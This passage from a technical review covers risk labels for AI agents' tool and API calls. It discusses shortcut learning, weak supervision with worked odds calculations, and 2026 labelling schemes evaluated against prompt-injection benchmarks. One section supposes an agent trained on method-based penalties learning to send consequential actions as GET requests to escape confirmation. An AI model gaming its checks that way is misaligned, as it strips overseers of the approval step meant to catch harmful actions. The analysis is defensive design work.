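There is some evidence that a model trained on risk labels can generalise to new tools. Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict a tool's risk level from its description. The network reduced the number of risky tools their system retrieved even when those tools were absent from the training data, so it had learned from the wording and hadn't just memorised the tools. Mistakes in the labels presumably carry over too. The labels were less cautious than the human expert about tools with vague descriptions, so a model trained on them could learn that a vague description means a safer tool.

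An ordinary test may not reveal the problem if developers label the test data with the same rule, because a model that has learned "GET means harmless" will answer every question correctly. Developers can check for this shortcut by showing the model the same operation twice, with its effect fully described, and changing only the method. If the decision changes, the model is relying on the method. They can then keep the method and change the effect, for example from returning a bucket's region to returning a password, and see whether the decision changes as it should.

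Hiding the HTTP method from the model during training would help a little. Retrieving a password from AWS uses POST and fetching the VPN key from Azure used GET, so these two similar operations would have opposite labels, and the model would probably learn to rate the risk of both somewhere in between. But the model could often infer the method from names such as "getUser".

### Training the agent itself

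Another inference is that the problem could be worse if developers use the labels to reward or penalise an agent, and not just to train a separate guard model. If the agent loses points for every unconfirmed request that isn't a GET, it can avoid the penalty by sending the same action as a GET where the server allows this. AWS's queue service accepts a GET request that adds a message, and Helton ran commands through the kubelet over a connection that opened with GET. The agent could learn to do this without intending to evade the rule, because training reinforces whatever completes the task without a penalty.

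Labels based on outcomes don't depend on the HTTP method. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* instructs its evaluator to assess what a risky call led to, not how risky the call is in itself. Under that rule, an agent would be penalized for a GET request that deleted a page but not for a POST request that looked one up. But an agent could also act recklessly, get lucky and receive no penalty. Developers also need a test environment that records the effects of each call.

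### Combining weak rules into one probability

Labels that are too unreliable to train on directly can still be useful evidence. Weak supervision creates training data by combining the labels from several imperfect rules into one probability. For API operations, the rules might use the HTTP method, the access level and words such as "delete" in the operation's name. The model then trains on a probability, such as a 3% chance that the operation is consequential, instead of the label "harmless".

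As an invented example, suppose 300 of 1,000 operations are consequential. Of these, 95% use a method other than GET and 90% are labeled Write. Of the other 700, 40% use a method other than GET and 30% are labeled Write. All operations not labeled Write are labeled Read.

GET therefore occurs in 15 of the 300 consequential operations (5%) and 420 of the 700 harmless ones (60%). The chance that a GET operation is consequential is 15 out of 435, or 3.4%.

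The access level can lower this further. Assume that the level doesn't depend on the method among consequential operations or among harmless ones. Then 10% of the 15 consequential operations and 70% of the 420 harmless ones have the level Read, which leaves 1.5 consequential operations among 295.5, or 0.5%. The table gives all four combinations.

| Method and level | Consequential | Harmless | Chance of being consequential |
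|---|---|---|---|
| GET, Read | 1.5 | 294 | 0.5% |
| GET, Write | 13.5 | 126 | 9.7% |
| Other method, Read | 28.5 | 196 | 12.7% |
| Other method, Write | 256.5 | 84 | 75.3% |

The same calculation is shorter with odds, the chance that an operation is consequential divided by the chance that it isn't. Each signal multiplies the odds by how common it is among consequential operations divided by how common it is among harmless ones:

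odds after GET and Read = (0.30 / 0.70) × (0.05 / 0.60) × (0.10 / 0.70) ≈ 0.005

The last factor is valid only if the level adds information beyond the method. If a system computed the level from the method, as Kubernetes does with its verbs, every GET operation would have the level Read, and the chance that one is consequential would stay at 3.4%. A developer who still multiplied by the last factor would get 0.5%, about a seventh of the true figure. If the agent's software skipped the confirmation prompt whenever the chance was below 1%, it would run all 435 GET operations without confirmation, including the 15 consequential ones.

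Developers also need to know how often each rule is wrong. The safest way to find out is to check the rules against a sample that people have labelled by hand. Some weak supervision methods instead estimate the error rates from how often the rules agree. This saves work, but it can badly overestimate the reliability of two rules that have the same source, because they will always agree.

Even a correct probability doesn't identify the dangerous operations. In the example, fetching a weather forecast and fetching a VPN key would both get 3.4% if the method were the only signal. Training on that figure keeps the model from becoming certain that GET is harmless, but the model needs other information to learn which 15 operations are dangerous.

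### Corrections before training

When a rule has no basis for a label, the agent's software should assume at run time that the operation is consequential. In training data, the same default can create a new shortcut, because the model may learn that any API with missing fields is dangerous. It is better to record the label as unknown and leave it out of the training target.

The system in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) blocks an agent's action by default, unless it can find a sufficiently good way to undo the action in a set of notes about each tool. It ignores disputed or withdrawn notes, and any that a language model drafted and nobody has approved. It therefore treats an action with only an unapproved note as one the agent can't undo.

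Developers need an override list to replace the inherited labels of known exceptions. It might include Azure's Get Messages, AWS's GetSecretValue and any Kubernetes permission on nodes/proxy. An override takes effect immediately in software that looks up labels, but may have little effect in training. Ten exceptions among 10,000 GET operations barely change a model's average error, so the model can ignore or memorise them. Developers can give the exceptions more weight and keep a few out of the training data. If the model also flags the ones it wasn't trained on, it has probably learned something more general than the list.

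Human reviewers can concentrate on operations where the signals disagree. In the worked example, the method and the level disagree on 364 of the 1,000 operations. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 12 hours, compared with 33 hours for the whole set. If the reviewers made no mistakes, missed risks would fall from 15 under the method alone to 1.5, and false alarms from 280 to 84.

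But if the permission level came from the HTTP method, the two would never disagree, so reviewers would check nothing and all 15 missed risks would remain. Reviewers should therefore also check some operations on which the two agree, starting with those whose descriptions mention passwords, keys or one-time use.

The same weakness affects AI annotators. The three that labelled tools for Li and colleagues agreed unanimously on about 72% of them, and the researchers accepted those labels without review. The human expert matched only 60% of the final labels in the sample, so the expert must have disagreed with some of the unanimous ones, unless the sample was very unusual. The expert's weighted kappa with the final labels was 0.362. Weighted kappa measures agreement, allowing for chance and for how far apart the answers are, and runs from 0 at the level expected by chance to 1 for perfect agreement.

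Each label also needs a record of when it was set and by which rule or person. Without this record, a developer can't tell which signals are copies of each other or find the labels to replace when a rule turns out to be wrong. The date matters because services change, as Railway did when it made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours.

### A separate field for each question

A single corrected label can still combine properties that a model should learn separately, such as how large a harm is and whether it can be reversed. The evaluator's instructions in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) describe mild outcomes as relatively small, limited in scope and often reversible, and severe ones as significant and often irreversible. A permanently deleted scratch file is a small but irreversible loss, and a ten-minute outage of a hospital's records system is serious but temporary,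 so neither fits that scale well. A model trained only on the word "mild" or "severe" couldn't learn which property had decided the label.

A record with separate fields would keep them apart. For the Railway operation that deleted PocketOS's database, it might look like this:

| Field | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Changes something | Yes | Copied from the GraphQL operation type |
| Reversibility | The customer can undo it for 48 hours | Railway's account of its new policy |
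| Severity | High for a live database, low for an empty test volume | Human reviewer |
| Disclosure | Sends no stored data to anyone | Human reviewer |

The existing convention fills in only the first row. Severity also depends on the particular volume, so a developer would have to split that row into two labels or set its value when the agent makes the call.

### What newer schemes add

Several labelling schemes from 2026 address parts of this problem. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) divides 85 tools in a business system into 45 that read, 24 that write and 16 that "commit". A commit has effects that are irreversible or extend beyond the caller's own area, such as publishing content to every store. Unlike HTTP methods and AWS access levels, this scheme separates some of the most serious changes from ordinary ones. But it uses the same label for irreversible effects and wide-reaching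 ones, so a permanent deletion in one store and a reversible announcement to every store are both commits.

Kang and colleagues score reversibility separately, from 0 to 1. A person writes down how to undo each tool's effect and how confident they are in the method. The score is lower if undoing the action has a cost, such as a cancellation fee. Actions that permanently use something up or affect the outside world score 0. For example, if the person's confidence is 0.95 and the fee reduces the score by a fifth, the score is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. This is below the threshold of 0.80, so the system refuses the action. A sequence of actions gets the score of its least reversible step.

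Other schemes, including the four-level scale in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, take a call's arguments into account. That scale puts searching a calendar at R0, adding a private event at R1, emailing someone outside the company at R2, and permanently deleting a file at R3. It can use MCP's hints, but only together with a local policy.

Pan and Hou give each tool a fixed starting risk level of low (0), medium (1), high (2) or critical (3). The software then adds or subtracts levels for certain features of the call, and calls that end up high or critical need approval. Creating tickets is normally low risk. Creating 50 at once adds one level for affecting more than ten items and another for being a batch, but working only in the user's own store subtracts one. The total is 1, or medium, so the call runs without approval.

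The sum can also understate the risk of a serious action. If a high-risk tool does something irreversible to one record in the user's own store, the score is 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1, which is medium, because the small scope cancels out the irreversibility. A developer could prevent this by always requiring approval for the tool, or by recording reversibility in a separate field that the discounts can't reduce.

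*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) labels each tool using five separate fields. One classes the tool's action as read, write or execute. The others record whether the action is on something local, external or physical, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy and whether that output is personal. A language model proposes the labels and people correct them.

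These fields allow rules about combinations of tools. One rule blocks an email if the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. Another blocks moderately or highly sensitive changes after the agent has read untrusted text from outside. Such rules can catch disclosures that a label on a single operation would miss, but they require software that tracks what the agent has read.

In *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a language model makes only one distinction among tools, marking them "write/execute" if they change data or cause an interaction with a third party. A message to an outsider therefore counts even if it changes nothing in the user's own files. The system counts calls to these tools and intervenes when a task uses many more than similar tasks have. A wrong label probably matters less here than in a confirmation rule, because it changes a total by one rather than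 removing the only warning.

| Scheme | Who or what assigns the labels | What can change them for a particular call |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: five risk levels | Three AI systems, with human review of wide disagreements | Nothing |
| Pan and Hou: read, write or commit, plus a risk level | The tool's registration, then a formula | The arguments and the user's role can change the risk level |
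| Kang and colleagues: a reversibility score | People | The current state of the data |
| *Do I Need the Cloud?*: four tiers | Fixed rules | The arguments |
| Ji and colleagues: five separate fields | A language model, then people | Nothing, though the rules can check arguments |
| Du and colleagues: write/execute or not | A language model | Nothing |

### How well the researchers tested them

Most of these tests measure a whole system, so a good result doesn't necessarily mean the labels were right. Li and colleagues checked the labels directly by comparing the AI's labels with a human expert's, but only for 150 tools.

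Their system gives the agent a list of five tools for each request and ranks risky tools lower, which can leave out tools the task needs. On the benchmark with the more abstract descriptions, adding the learned risk score cut the share of tools at level 3 or above from 18.8% to 13.8%. But when the task needed such a tool, the list included one in 50.6% of cases, down from 66.0%. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) also controls which tools an agent can see, but combines risk levels with conditions for authorisation, so a risky tool needn't be hidden permanently.

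Pan and Hou report that 23 of 1,247 write and commit calls (1.8%) had their risk level raised unnecessarily over four weeks. If their average escalation rate of 18.3% applies to these calls, about 228 were raised, and roughly one in ten of those increases was unnecessary. These figures don't measure missed risks, and finding those would require checking the calls whose level the system left unchanged.

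Ji and colleagues blocked every attack in two benchmarks, including AgentDojo, where 39% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. They tested the rules assuming the labels were correct. One of their tests produced two false alarms, both because the agent had read Wikipedia, which they had labelled untrusted, before recording health data or booking an appointment. They suggest labelling Wikipedia trusted, which would stop the false alarms but seems risky because almost anyone can edit the site.

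Du and colleagues tested their defence by adding one part at a time. On one benchmark, adding limits on unusual activity reduced successful attacks from 5.9% to 1.4%, but also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. The limits cover total calls and the amount of text processed as well as write/execute calls, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

Kang and colleagues tried six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. In the shop, the score of one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213, probably because customers sometimes want something irreversible and refusing it fails the task. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't measure how much harm the system prevented.

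*Do I Need the Cloud?* comes closest to testing what risk labels add to a trained model. A small language model proposes each action, and a second, simpler model estimates whether the action is wrong and should go to a stronger language model. The researcher trained two versions of the second model, one with information about risk and one without. When both versions sent the same share of actions to the stronger model, the system completed 82.7% of 52 tasks with either version. It made two risky mistakes with the risk information and three without it, a difference too small to support any conclusion.

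The lack of a clear benefit isn't surprising, because the second model was predicting whether an action was wrong, not how much harm it would do. Deleting a database is more serious than renaming a file, but the agent isn't necessarily more likely to choose it by mistake. A system that decides when to ask the user needs to estimate both the chance of a mistake and the harm it would do, and training on risk labels can supply only the harm estimate.
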